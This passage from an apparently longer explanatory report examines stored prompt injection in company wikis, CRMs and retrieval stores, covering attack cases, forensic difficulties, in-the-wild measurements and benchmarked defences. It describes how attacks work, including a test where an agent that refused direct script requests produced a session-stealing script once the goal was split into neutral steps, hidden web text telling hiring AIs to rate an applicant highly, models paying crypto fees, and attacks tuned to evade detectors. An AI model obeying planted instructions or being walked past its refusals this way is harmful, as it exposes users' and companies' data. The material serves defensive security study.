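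David C also fears that language models will bring a wave of break-ins like the one SQL injection caused. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases but few had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of break-ins to bring better defaults. Companies are now adding language models to most of their software, and they are in a worse position in one respect, because prompt injection has no complete remedy, while web developers already had one for SQL injection and only needed to use it.

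### The Samy worm

The Samy worm shows how far a stored attack can spread when the interpreter is reliable. On 4 October 2005, a user named Samy added a script to his profile on MySpace, which had over 32 million users. MySpace filtered profiles against a list of forbidden code, but he wrote the script in ways the list didn't cover. When logged-in users viewed his profile, the script made their browsers add Samy as a friend and add a line calling him their hero, along with a copy of the script, to their own profiles.

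More than a million profiles had the script before MySpace took the whole site offline to stop it. Grossman compares it with the network worms of the time. Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web servers in 2001, infected 359,000 computers in its first 24 hours, and Blaster, which attacked Windows in 2003, infected 336,000. Those worms searched for victims by sending traffic to random addresses, and much of that traffic was wasted. The MySpace worm spread when users visited an infected page. Grossman's company, WhiteHat Security, sold website security, but the comparison doesn't depend on his sales pitch. He also points out that denying access to the infected site stops worms like Samy.

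No documented prompt injection comes close to that scale. Morris II and the attacks on commercial products were researchers' demonstrations. A small outbreak could have gone unnoticed, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none has happened.

The differences between browsers and models would also slow such a worm. Samy's script worked on practically every logged-in visitor, whereas an injected instruction would have to enter each agent's context, get the model to follow it and be copied intact. The worm would also need a shared place to spread. MySpace profiles were visible across the site, but only a company's own staff and agents can see a lead in its CRM, so a worm would have to reach other companies by email or a shared document. However, many companies use the same few models and agent platforms, so an instruction that works at one may well work at others.

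### A prompt that produced a real script

An attacker can also chain the two attacks. *The Hidden Risk of Corporate AI Models* (Hensitskyi, 2026) describes a test by the Polish security company Securitum of a web application with a text editor and an AI agent. The application displayed a script in the editor as harmless text. However, the agent could read the document and suggest edits in a "Proposed changes" panel, and the application did not properly sanitize those suggestions before displaying them.

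Hensitskyi put a simple script in the editor as plain text. He then asked the agent to collect the text in the document and rewrite it as working code, without the encoding that would have made it harmless. The agent refused direct requests to run scripts, but it complied more when he split the goal across a series of neutral requests. It eventually produced a script that ran in the browser from the panel. He used this to load another program and to send the user's session identifier to a server outside the application. Someone with that identifier can sometimes take over the user's logged-in session.

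This was stored XSS, but only partly a stored prompt injection, because Hensitskyi typed the prompts himself. He suggests that an attacker could persuade a user to paste in a document containing the instructions, but he doesn't report testing that. The difference matters because the agent complied only after several messages, and a planted entry can't adapt to each reply as a person typing messages can.

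NetExperiments' teaching exercise *LLM-mediated Stored XSS* comes closer to the stored form. Its practice website lets users publish posts and has a button that summarises them. One post is a long, otherwise harmless review of a television series that ends with a request to include a certain piece of HTML in the summary. When someone presses the button, the model includes the HTML and the browser runs the code in it. The site is vulnerable by design, so the exercise demonstrates the mechanism but does not show how common the flaw is.

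Here the web's defences work fully because the last interpreter in the chain is a browser. NetExperiments recommends running the model's text through a sanitiser, which removes any HTML not on a short list of permitted tags, before the site stores or displays it. Alternatively, the model can return plain values, such as a title and a summary, for the site to insert into a safe template. Hensitskyi advises developers to treat the model's output as untrusted user input and to use a Content Security Policy. These measures stop the script even if the model follows all of the attacker's instructions, but they do not prevent misleading summaries or undo tool calls that the agent has already made.

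### What web security can still teach

Bryant's way of testing adapts well to stored prompt injection. He leaves harmless scripts in many fields of a service and waits for one to run. A company could leave a harmless instruction that asks any assistant reading the entry to include a made-up word in its answer, then look for the word in summaries, notes and replies. Bryant points out that log viewers, administration screens and analysis tools often read the same customer database as the main website. The made-up word could likewise reveal an assistant that nobody remembered connecting to the store. If the word doesn't appear, the company has learned less, because the same instruction might work next time. It should therefore repeat the test with different wordings and questions.

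GoDaddy's repair would only partly work against prompt injection. Nearly four months after Bryant's report, its developers stopped the website from accepting scripts as customers' names, rather than encoding the names in every internal system that displayed them. Bryant thought that a company should ideally do both, but that cleaning the stored data helps a lot when many systems read it. Names were easy to filter because they hardly ever contain angle brackets. A filter can also protect other fields with a narrow purpose, for example by limiting a phone number to digits or the name of a car to 40 characters, which leaves little room for an instruction. It can't do this for the description in a support ticket, because customers need space to explain a problem and usually ask someone to act on it.

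## Why stored attacks are harder to notice than reflected ones

A company that suspects someone has manipulated its assistant will check the logs. If the malicious instructions arrived with a request, one conversation log usually contains both the instructions and the harm they caused, but if they were already in the knowledge store, the investigator has to piece the attack together from several logs.

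### The same theft in two sets of logs

This case is fictional, but researchers have demonstrated both stored and reflected attacks. A wholesaler's AI sales assistant can read the whole CRM. On 14 April it puts customers' email addresses in an image URL, and an employee's browser sends them to an outside server when it loads the image. A week later, the security team notices the unfamiliar server in its network logs and looks for the cause.

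In the reflected version, a salesperson pasted an email from a possible customer into the assistant and asked for a summary. The email contained the instructions. The assistant's log contains the whole attack in a single conversation, from the pasted text to the answer with the image. The salesperson remembers the email, and the mailbox still has the sender's address.

In the stored version, a stranger submitted the company's web form on 3 March, with instructions in the description field. The web server logged an ordinary form submission, and the CRM logged a new lead. Forty-two days later, a salesperson asked the assistant to summarise the leads from March. The assistant's log contains that question, a query that returned 60 leads, a second query for customers' email addresses, and the answer. The only odd entry before the answer is the second query, which the salesperson had not asked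 for.

| What the investigator wants to know | Reflected attack | Stored attack |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the instructions? | In the conversation that did the harm | In one of 60 leads |
| Who made the request? | The salesperson who pasted the email | A salesperson who never saw the attacker's text |
| When did the attacker act? | Shortly before the theft | 42 days before the theft |
| Which records show the attack? | The assistant's log and the mailbox | The assistant's log, the CRM's history and the web server's log |
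| Which other requests are affected? | None | Any that loaded the lead since 3 March |

If the assistant's log includes the text of all 60 leads, the investigator can search it. If it lists only their record numbers, the investigator has to open each lead in the CRM, where someone may have edited it since.

Xie and colleagues had a better record in their tests because they tracked which stored text entered the later session's context. The wholesaler would need such a record too. Without it, the investigator can find a suspicious lead but can't be sure the assistant read it before the theft.

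### Time, person, system and content

If the wholesaler's web server deletes its logs after 30 days, the 42-day gap means the attacker's network address is gone before the theft happens. Monitoring software that looks for suspicious events close together also misses the connection between a form submission in March and a database query in April.

In a stored attack, the logs also show the victim's name on the request instead of the attacker's. That employee did nothing unusual, and suspending their account wouldn't help, because the next colleague who asks about the March leads could trigger the same instructions. The attacker and victim are also different people in a reflected attack, but there the victim handled the attacker's text and can show it to the investigator.

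The evidence is also spread across separate systems, often run by separate teams. The web server identifies the attacker by network address, the CRM identifies the lead by record number, and the assistant's log identifies the conversation by a different number. An investigator can match these entries only if the assistant logged the lead's record number and the CRM logged the exact time of the submission. When a service such as Slack or Bing makes the request that sends the data out, part of the evidence is in another company's logs.

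Finally, the question that triggers the attack is harmless, so a filter that reads only the question can't detect the attack. There may also be no question to filter. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that an indirect injection may work without any direct input from the user. For example, an agent that sorts new tickets every hour would read a planted ticket without anyone asking it to.

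### Entries that act only on some requests

A planted page about refunds loads only for related questions. An attacker can narrow the effect further by writing instructions that apply only to certain users, such as those who work in finance. The model can check this if the application puts the user's job title in the context, or guess from the question.

The assistant reads the refunds page from earlier 20 times a day, and the injected instructions take effect in 5 per cent of readings. If they work only when finance staff ask, and finance accounts for one reading in a hundred, the expected activations fall from one a day to one every hundred days. But the page also becomes much harder to catch by testing. Fifty test questions would trigger the unconditional page two or three times on average, while a tester outside finance could ask thousands and see nothing wrong.

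*Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (Atta, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) describes stored instructions that stay dormant until a keyword, a user's role, a tool's output or a particular time triggers them. In the paper's 1,700 tests on five models or platforms, ChatGPT blocked about 85 per cent of the attacks, while Mixtral and LLaMA3 carried out nearly half. These figures also cover poisoned tools, planted documents and attempts to change the user's role, so they don't show how reliably a model follows a conditional instruction. The models are now old, and the paper promotes a security framework from Atta's consultancy.

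Hidden instructions on the public web can depend on which AI agent reads them. *Fooling AI Agents*, a report from the Unit 42 threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a personal website with hidden text that tells hiring software to rate its owner as extremely qualified but denies access to other AI agents.

However, a condition adds text to the entry, which can make the attack easier to notice. A sentence in a refund policy about the reader's department would look strange to anyone who read it.

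### Harm that leaves the answer correct

Companies often learn that software is faulty because users complain. A salesperson who asks for a summary of the March leads and gets an accurate one has no reason to complain, even if the assistant also followed an instruction planted in one of the records. A reviewer who graded the summary for accuracy would find nothing wrong either.

A reflected attack can also leave the answer correct, but it ends with that request. A stored entry remains in place, so the theft can continue unnoticed while the answers stay correct. Xie and colleagues call controlling such side effects one of the hardest problems for agents that keep information between sessions.

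### Four guardrails and what they missed

A guardrail is a separate classifier that inspects a model's inputs or outputs and flags attacks. Xie and colleagues tested four open-source guardrails on their stored attacks, once in the session where the attacker planted the text and again in the session where it reappeared. The second test included only attacks that the agent had saved and later loaded.

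| Guardrail | Flagged when planted | Flagged when it came back |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 14.8% | 36.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Even PIGuard, the best of the four, missed almost two thirds of the attacks at the later stage. The other three come from Meta. Llama Guard's low scores are unsurprising because it was built mainly to recognise harmful content, such as advice on violence, and a polite request to remember a supplier's new address contains nothing of that kind.

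The results don't establish Xie and colleagues' conclusion that these guardrails fail because their designers treated each interaction as separate. To test it, they would have to give the same guardrails the same attacks in a single session, with nothing stored. If PIGuard again flagged about 15 per cent, the problem would be the wording of the attacks, not the storage. Wording is a likely cause, because many of the attacks plant false facts or preferences, which may not look like commands.

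The published results also don't include how often the guardrails flagged harmless text. If PIGuard flagged a third of ordinary stored notes, its 36.2 per cent detection rate would be almost useless for telling attacks from harmless notes. Four small, freely available classifiers also can't represent every commercial product.

### What a stored entry gives the defender

One large disadvantage of a stored attack for the attacker is that the text stays where it is. A reflected injection may survive only in a conversation log, if the company keeps one, but a lead planted in the CRM will still be there next month, when the company may have a better scanner.

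Running the same scanner on the same text again adds little, because it will usually produce the same result. Checking the records again helps when there is new information. Once an investigator has found one planted lead, the company can search every record for similar wording and find copies that haven't taken effect yet. It can also look up which conversations loaded the lead, and keep the text as evidence.

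*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) identified 9,676 web pages with injected instructions in a crawl from October 2025, then looked for older copies in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with an archived copy from about a year earlier, 65.8 per cent already contained an injection. That figure can't tell us what share of all injections last a year, because the sample left out pages whose owners had removed the injection before October. It does show that injections can stay in public view for a long time, and that someone who looks for them can find them.

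Stored evidence can also disappear. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited the pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone, for example because a job listing had closed. A customer who can edit their own ticket could remove the instructions after the theft, and only a system that keeps old versions would still have them.

The model reading a page sometimes points out an injection in it. Across 5,200 test runs in which models summarised pages with injections, closed-source models pointed out the injection in 25.1 per cent of runs and small open models in 4.8 per cent. In six runs, though, a model identified the injection and still followed it.

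The claim that stored attacks are harder to detect rests on several kinds of support. A filter on the user's question can't, by definition, detect an instruction planted in the store. Tests show that four particular guardrails miss most stored attacks. The argument that investigators need longer to trace a stored attack is based on how companies keep their logs, and none of the studies above timed an investigation or compared detection rates for stored and reflected attacks. This argument is convincing for an investigator who starts from a harmful answer and works backwards, but a team that regularly searches the store may well find a stored attack more easily than a reflected one.

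### Attacks outside research in 2026

The best count of real injections comes from the same study by Khodayari and colleagues. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, added results from two search engines for internet-connected devices, and found 31,206 possible injections. They confirmed about half of these (15,387) after checking them, partly by hand. In the web crawl alone, roughly eight pages in a million contained an injection.

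Most of these injections have little in common with a planted customer record. Site operators put 80.6 per cent of those in the crawl on their own sites, often to keep AI crawlers away from their content. Another 17.6 per cent came from contributors, such as people who post job advertisements, and 1.8 per cent came from comments and similar user input. Those last two groups most closely match an outsider writing into someone else's data store. Only 13 of the confirmed injections were attempts to extract data, while over half told the model to produce rubbish, such as strings of random numbers, which a user would notice at once.

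Google searched the same public archive, which adds two to three billion pages a month. It looked for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and then had people check the results. Malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no absolute count, so the starting number could have been very small. It found few attempts at data theft, and these were crude. The more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025 hardly appeared.

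Security companies also find attacks through their own products. Unit 42 described 12 cases in March 2026. In its data, 28.6 per cent of injections were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2 per cent to destroy data and 9.5 per cent to get past automated moderation. One scam advertisement contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a real AI reviewer.

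*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten verified examples that Forcepoint found by searching for common trigger phrases. One gave an agent full instructions for a $5,000 payment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compares Forcepoint's report with Google's and notes that neither found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tooling.

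The closest thing to financial evidence of an attack comes from Zscaler, another security company. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that one website hid instructions for agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. In Zscaler's sandbox, 4 of 26 models paid. The attacker's real wallet had received payments, but none matched the requested fee, so there is no sign that an agent outside the sandbox paid.

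Criminals are at least talking about the subject. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes a study of 16 underground forums by the security company Bitsight. Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and a common standard for connecting agents to tools rose by 67 per cent between February and August 2026. The figure combines all three topics and doesn't measure attacks. One forum member described using a browser agent to break into a company's account on Notion, which many companies use as a wiki. The report doesn't mention planted instructions, but someone with that access could have left some.

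### What the lack of confirmed cases is worth

None of these reports confirms a theft through a planted wiki page or customer record. How much that tells us depends on how likely such a theft would be to become public. If each attack has a chance *d* of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attacks all stay hidden is

*(1 − d)^n*

If half of all attacks became public, the chance of hearing about none of five attacks would be only 3 per cent. If only one in a hundred did, the chance of hearing about none would be 37 per cent after 100 attacks and still about 5 per cent after 300.

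Nobody knows *d*, but it is probably low for quiet thefts from company systems, because the company has to notice the theft, trace it to a planted entry and decide to tell the public. Large web scans can't make up for the unreported cases, because they mostly miss pages behind a login, which is where wikis and CRMs are. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound for this and other reasons, including that they searched only for known phrases.

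For large or noisy attacks, *d* should be much higher. If planted records regularly made assistants send customers to false websites or delete data, some of those customers and companies would complain, and investigators would have many cases to compare. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that such attacks were not common in 2026. It is only weak evidence against small thefts, such as an attacker planting one lead to steal one customer list.

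## Screening entries when they are written and when they are read

A company can't learn from public reports whether anyone has planted text in its own wiki or CRM, but it can check text as it arrives, scan the store at intervals, or check passages just before the model reads them. Of the 56 defence papers that Xu and colleagues classified, 33 propose defences that act during retrieval or later and only 4 propose ways to protect the store itself, although the attacks in 42 of the 64 attack papers begin with planted text.

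### Cleaning text as it arrives

The simplest checks restrict the form of the text. A field for a date or a product code can reject everything else, including sentences. Length limits are less effective. If Salesforce customers cut the Description field from 42,000 characters to 1,000, an attacker could still write about 170 words, and the false accounts in PoisonedRAG needed only about 30. A shorter field does make it harder to hide an instruction in ordinary text, and an employee is more likely to read all of it.

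Removing hidden text is more useful. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites Khodayari and colleagues' finding that roughly 70 per cent of injections on the web were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata. Before saving a submission, the software can extract only the text a reader would see, convert unusual Unicode characters to their standard forms and delete invisible ones. The deletion step needs a few exceptions, because Persian and several Indian languages use some invisible characters to join or separate letters.

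The software can also decode text that an attacker has disguised. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, collapse extra spaces and decode two common encodings before searching for suspicious phrases. They do this to users' questions, but the same steps would suit a ticket or a lead.

After this cleaning, an employee and a model see the same words. An instruction in plain view is still there.

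### Classifiers on incoming text

An early idea for finding planted text was to measure how surprising it is to a language model. The usual measure is perplexity,

*Perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))*

where *n* is the number of tokens and *P* is the probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it. Ordinary prose has low perplexity and jumbled words have high perplexity. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reviews a proposal to discard high-perplexity passages before indexing. This suited early planted text, which was often garbled, but the review considers it largely ineffective against fluent text. It could also discard genuine tickets that contain error logs or lists of part numbers.

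Trained classifiers look for wording typical of attacks. In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two of them on six document collections. Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M caught almost every document with an explicit command, but it also flagged 27.9 per cent of genuine documents on average. That rate ranged from 0.3 per cent in a collection of scientific texts to 57.5 per cent in one taken from Wikipedia. The other classifier, DataSentinel, flagged only 0.4 per cent of genuine documents, but it missed 19 to 70 per cent of the commands, depending on the phrasing, and over 97 per cent of PoisonedRAG's false statements.

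Prompt-Guard's detection rate is just as unstable, since it missed most of the stored attacks in Xie and colleagues' guardrail test. A company therefore can't rely on a classifier's published rates. It should measure false alarms on a sample of its own tickets and pages, and detection on test entries that resemble the attacks it expects.

### Scanning the whole store with CleanBase

These classifiers evaluate each document separately. CleanBase, which Jin and colleagues propose, looks for unusually similar documents, because attackers often plant several versions of a text to fill more of the context.

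The input is the whole store. An encoder computes an embedding for each document, and CleanBase links each document to the ten with the closest embeddings, measured by cosine similarity. At this point nearly every genuine document has links too, so the software keeps only the strongest. It takes a random half of the links, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarity scores, and deletes every link that doesn't exceed the threshold

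*τ = μ + 2.5σ*

It then searches for cliques, groups of at least three documents that are all linked to one another, and flags every document in a clique. The procedure doesn't depend on the documents containing commands, so it can also find planted facts.

Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase on collections of 5,183 to 5.4 million documents, using nine kinds of attack. CleanBase wrongly flagged 1.9 per cent of genuine documents on average. It found at least 98 per cent of the documents with explicit commands and 94 per cent of the false statements from PoisonedRAG's basic version. It found 66 per cent of the false statements when the attacker had used the encoder's internals to tune them.

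In one collection, removing the documents CleanBase flagged reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 97 to 6 per cent. Models gave the attacker's answer about 6 per cent of the time even when the search returned no planted documents, so the rate could hardly have fallen further. CleanBase scanned 57,638 financial documents in one minute, compared with 13 minutes for Prompt-Guard and over ten hours for DataSentinel. It adds no delay when users ask questions.

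Its main weakness is that it can't find one or two planted entries, since a clique needs three. It can also miss three. If each pair independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its link, the chance that all three links survive is 0.9³, or 73 per cent. With five planted entries, each belongs to six possible groups of three, so a missing link matters much less.

Attackers who depend on a search succeed less often when they plant fewer entries. In the financial collection, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 42 to 29 per cent when the attacker planted two documents per question instead of five. But attacks like ForcedLeak need only one planted sales lead, because an employee who asks about that lead will load it, so CleanBase offers little protection against them.

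Company data may also produce more false alarms than these collections did. After a service failure, hundreds of customers may send nearly identical tickets, and a legal department may store dozens of contracts based on one template. Both sets of documents would form cliques. Jin and colleagues argue that wrongly removing documents does little harm because others contain the same information. This is reasonable for an encyclopedia, but a customer record may be the only one of its kind, so an employee should review it before anyone deletes it.

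### Five planted entries among half a million

Suppose a store has 500,000 entries, 5 of which are planted. A detector finds 95 per cent of planted entries and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine ones. On average it flags 4.75 planted entries and 5,000 genuine ones, so only about one flag in 1,050 is correct. If an employee needs two minutes per flag, the review takes 167 hours, or more than four working weeks.

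A detector that found every planted entry would barely raise the share of flags that are real, because it would add only a quarter of an entry to those flagged. The false-alarm rate matters far more. At CleanBase's average rate of 1.9 per cent, the number of flagged entries would grow to 9,500. For half of the flags to be real, the rate would have to fall to 0.001 per cent, a thousandth of the rate in the example.

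The calculation is easier to adapt in terms of odds:

*Odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)*

Here a flag makes the odds that an entry was planted 95 times higher. That is strong evidence, but the odds started at one in 100,000. The company can start from better odds by ranking the flags by write path, since strangers can submit a web form but can't normally edit the wiki. Suppose 20,000 entries came from public forms, emails and customers' comments, and 4 of the 5 planted entries are among them.

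| Write path | Entries | Planted | False alarms | Planted entries flagged | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to outsiders | 20,000 | 4 | 200 | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| Employees only | 480,000 | 1 | 4,800 | 0.95 | 160 hours |

With the same detector, about one flag in 54 in the first group is now real. A team that reviews that group first finds, on average, four-fifths of the planted entries the detector can catch by doing 4 per cent of the work. Checking entries as they arrive spreads the work out further. If outsiders submit 300 entries a day, the detector wrongly flags about three, which the employees who handle those leads or tickets can review.

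The ranking is only as reliable as its assumption about where attackers write. A page planted through a stolen employee account would rank near the bottom. A help article that an agent wrote from a customer's ticket would also rank low unless the company ranked it with the ticket.

Reviewers could also reduce their workload by checking only entries that two detectors flag. If both detectors had the rates in the example and made independent mistakes, 50 false alarms and 4.5 planted entries would remain. But two classifiers that react to imperative sentences won't make independent mistakes, because both will flag the same manuals. CleanBase and a classifier make different mistakes, but reviewing only entries that both flag would miss every planted entry that has no near-copies.

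### Checking a passage against the question

When the model is about to read a passage, the software also has the user's question. Rai gives the example of an instruction to delete all previous output, which belongs in a disk-utility manual but looks like an attack in a news article. A detector given the user's question has a better chance of telling legitimate instructions from attacks.

Rai's detector, nokast-secureRAG, published in October 2026, is a small language model that runs between the search and the main model. It takes the user's question followed by the retrieved text, writes a short explanation, and then labels the pair safe, suspicious or a malicious instruction. The application can then withhold the text from the main model.

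To train the detector, Rai had a larger model write 5,233 pairs of questions and retrieved texts, some containing attacks, and label them. A second large model labelled the pairs again without access to the first labels, and the labels matched for 95 per cent of pairs. Rai trained the detector only on pairs with matching labels and tested it on 659 others, which included 311 attacks and 342 harmless texts.

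Rai also wrote 120 test pairs in which the same sentence appears in two texts, harmless in one and malicious in the other. The last column shows how often each detector classified both texts in a pair correctly.

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Both texts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
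| Search for known phrases | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |

The comparison favours Rai's model, because the same generator produced its training and test data, and some attack phrasings appear in both. The other detectors were not trained on that data and were given only the retrieved text. The test data is synthetic and all in English, so the rates on real company records could be quite different.

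The question matters less than the detector's design suggests. When Rai left it blank, the detector still found 98.7 per cent of attacks and flagged 3.8 per cent of harmless texts. A company could therefore run the same model when text arrives, before anyone has asked a question. In batches, the model took 37 milliseconds per text on Rai's machine, so half a million short entries would take about five hours. A single request took between 293 and 404 milliseconds, which is well above Rai's target of 100 and may be noticeable to users.

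The detector misses almost all planted facts. Rai gave it 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, and it labelled 298 safe. The same model caught 14.3 per cent before training, so training it to recognise commands seems to have made it less likely to flag anything else. Rai accepts this as a limit of the detector's scope, since the passages contain no instructions, and recommends a separate check on facts.

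Flags at reading time are also easier to review if the planted entry is popular. The model reads the planted refunds page from earlier in 20 of its 2,000 queries a day. With Rai's rates, the detector would flag nearly all 20 of those readings and about 51 harmless ones, so more than a quarter of the flags would be real. The real flags would all involve the same page, so it would stand out if the company grouped flags by page. A planted lead that one employee opens once would produce a single flag among about fifty false alarms that day.

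### A framework with three layers

Ahmed and colleagues published a framework in June 2026 that checks a chatbot's text at three points. Layer 1 compares the user's question with known attack phrases and scores it with a trained classifier, but it does not check stored text.

Layer 2 assembles the context and labels each part as coming from the operator, the store or the user. It tells the model to refuse any directive from the store or the user that conflicts with the operator's. It also searches each retrieved passage for phrases meant to override the model's instructions or give the model a new role, and removes or marks the passages that match.

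Layer 3 checks the finished answer and blocks it if it closely resembles the system instructions, contains phrases typical of a successful injection or gets a high score from a harmful-content classifier. If an answer is very different from the chatbot's normal style, the framework refers it to a person. These rules might not catch an accurate summary with customers' email addresses in an image link, as in ForcedLeak.

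The test used a customer-support chatbot with 500 documents and three older models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Across 284 attacks, the success rate fell from 71.4 per cent without the framework to 11.3 per cent with it. The framework wrongly blocked or altered 4.8 per cent of harmless questions and added a median delay of 61 milliseconds, about 10 of which were spent scanning passages.

Only 100 of the 284 attacks came through documents, and the headline result combines them with the rest. Layer 2, the only layer that inspects stored text, reduced overall attack success to 51.8 per cent when used alone. The false-alarm rate was measured on users' questions, not documents, so the test doesn't show how many genuine wiki pages the phrase search would remove. Of the 32 attacks that still succeeded, 8 used documents that implied an instruction without stating it, such as a help article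 ending with a remark about how replies should sound.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The attacks in the data description add up to 2,240, but the table lists 2,840. Layer 1 alone wrongly stopped 5.1 per cent of harmless questions, more than the full framework did, although adding checks shouldn't let more questions through. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to Layer 2 removing injections before they reach Layer 3, but harmless questions contain no injections to remove.

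They also claim that the layers together do more than the sum of their separate effects, but the separate reductions add up to 79.6 percentage points and the combined reduction was 60.1. The layers still seem to complement each other, since fewer attacks succeeded than the 17.3 per cent expected if each layer had independently removed the same share as it did alone. That supports combining checks, but the finding needs repeating with more stored attacks and current models.

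### Comparing passages with each other

A false refund period looks normal until it appears next to the correct one, so several defences compare the passages that a search returns. TrustRAG groups them by similarity and, according to *DenialRAG* (2026), removes those that seem inconsistent with the other passages or with the model's own knowledge.

In Jin and colleagues' tests, TrustRAG reduced attack success to about 9 per cent on average, similar to CleanBase. But it removed useful passages, and the share of ordinary questions for which the search supplied at least one correct document fell from 66.0 to 55.4 per cent. The time per question rose from 8.4 to 19.9 seconds. ReliabilityRAG, which writes an answer from each passage and compares the answers, took 163 seconds. In the one setting where it was tested, the attack succeeded 85 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent without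 a defence.

Other methods examine how the retrieved passages affect the model. TRACE, from *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), identifies the words that most influence the answer and raises an alarm when the same words recur across several retrieved documents. This suits attacks that plant several texts supporting one false answer, but there is no such recurrence to detect when an attacker plants only one page.

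*When Context Bites* (2026) presents D-SCAN, which trains a simple classifier on the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. It can identify the passage responsible for an attack. The experiments replaced two of every five retrieved passages with planted ones, so they don't test an attack with only one planted entry either. D-SCAN also needs access to the model's internal states, which companies that use a model through a commercial service usually don't have.

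### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG splits the retrieved passages into groups, generates an answer from each group separately and combines the answers by voting. A planted passage therefore can't affect how the model processes passages in other groups.

In the simplest version, each passage is its own group. If *b* of the retrieved passages are planted, they can contribute at most *b* votes, so the correct answer wins whenever more than *b* genuine passages give it. With one planted passage among five, two correct votes are enough. This guarantee holds however the attacker words the planted passages, because each passage gets only one vote.

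The guarantee needs more genuine passages than many companies have. If one wiki page gives the correct refund period and a planted page gives another, the vote is tied. If the attacker has altered the only page, the false answer wins. Xu and colleagues report that even on public question sets, RobustRAG could guarantee a correct answer for 69 to 71 per cent of questions in a multiple-choice set, but only 31 to 38 per cent when the model had to write the answer itself. Voting also doesn't work for a summary of 60 sales leads, because each lead appears only once and no other entry can outvote a false one.

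AstuteRAG also draws on the model's own knowledge, which helps with questions about geography but not about a company's refund policy. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes an agent that screens retrieved documents for disagreement and for signs that they were planted, then checks whether each document supports the finished answer and gives the user a trust score. An answer copied from an altered page would pass the support check, so the agent has to catch the page during the initial screening.

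| Method | Finds commands | Finds planted facts | Works on a single entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hidden text | Hidden ones | Hidden ones | Yes |
| Perplexity | If garbled | If garbled | Yes |
| Classifiers of wording, including nokast-secureRAG | Often | Rarely | Yes |
| Phrase search in the layered framework | Explicit ones | No | Yes |
| CleanBase | If several are alike | If several are alike | No, it needs three |
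| TRACE | If several support one answer | If several support one answer | No |
| Voting on separate answers | If they change the answer | If genuine passages outnumber them | Yes, with enough genuine passages |

A single planted fact on a subject that no other page covers passes every check in the table, because it contains no command, resembles no other entry and contradicts nothing in the store.

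### When the attacker knows about the screening

Most of the detection rates above come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Published defences have done much worse when attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger, adaptive attacks bypassed defences against both prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules).

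CleanBase missed 5.7 per cent of the documents from PoisonedRAG's basic version, 20.3 per cent once the attacker had made them less alike, and 96.1 per cent against an attacker who knew all the details of CleanBase and the retrieval system. This last attack succeeded 37.3 per cent of the time with CleanBase in place and 38.7 per cent without it, so the scan had almost no effect. Avoiding detection did make the attack less successful, since the original version had succeeded 48.8 per cent of the time with no defence.

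Xu and colleagues found that few defence papers include such a test, and name RobustRAG as one of the exceptions. Rai acknowledges not running one, as do Ahmed and colleagues. Rai has released nokast-secureRAG publicly, which lets other researchers check the results but also lets attackers test in private whether a text would pass.

When attackers adapt to a detector, the base-rate problem gets worse, because the detector finds fewer planted entries but raises just as many false alarms. If the detector in the earlier example found 20 per cent of planted entries instead of 95, the team would still review 5,000 genuine entries and would find, on average, one planted entry.

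Screening is still worth having against careless attackers, and most of the injections researchers found on the public web in 2026 were crude. Even a careful attacker can adapt an entry only to the screening in use when they plant it, so it is worth scanning old entries again whenever the detector changes.

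## Limiting what a planted instruction can do

Screening will miss some planted entries, and models will follow some of those, but a company can still limit the damage. SalesBleed worked because the model treated a lead as an instruction, the agent could access customer accounts and act without an employee's approval, and its answer could carry data to the attacker's server. Changing any one of these conditions would have stopped the theft or reduced it.

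### Fewer tools around strangers' text

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. A salesperson who wants a summary of new leads doesn't need the agent to read the Accounts table or post in Slack. A company could build a separate agent that can only read leads. The ServiceNow attack got around narrow tools by having one agent call others with wider access, so the company would also have to block those calls.

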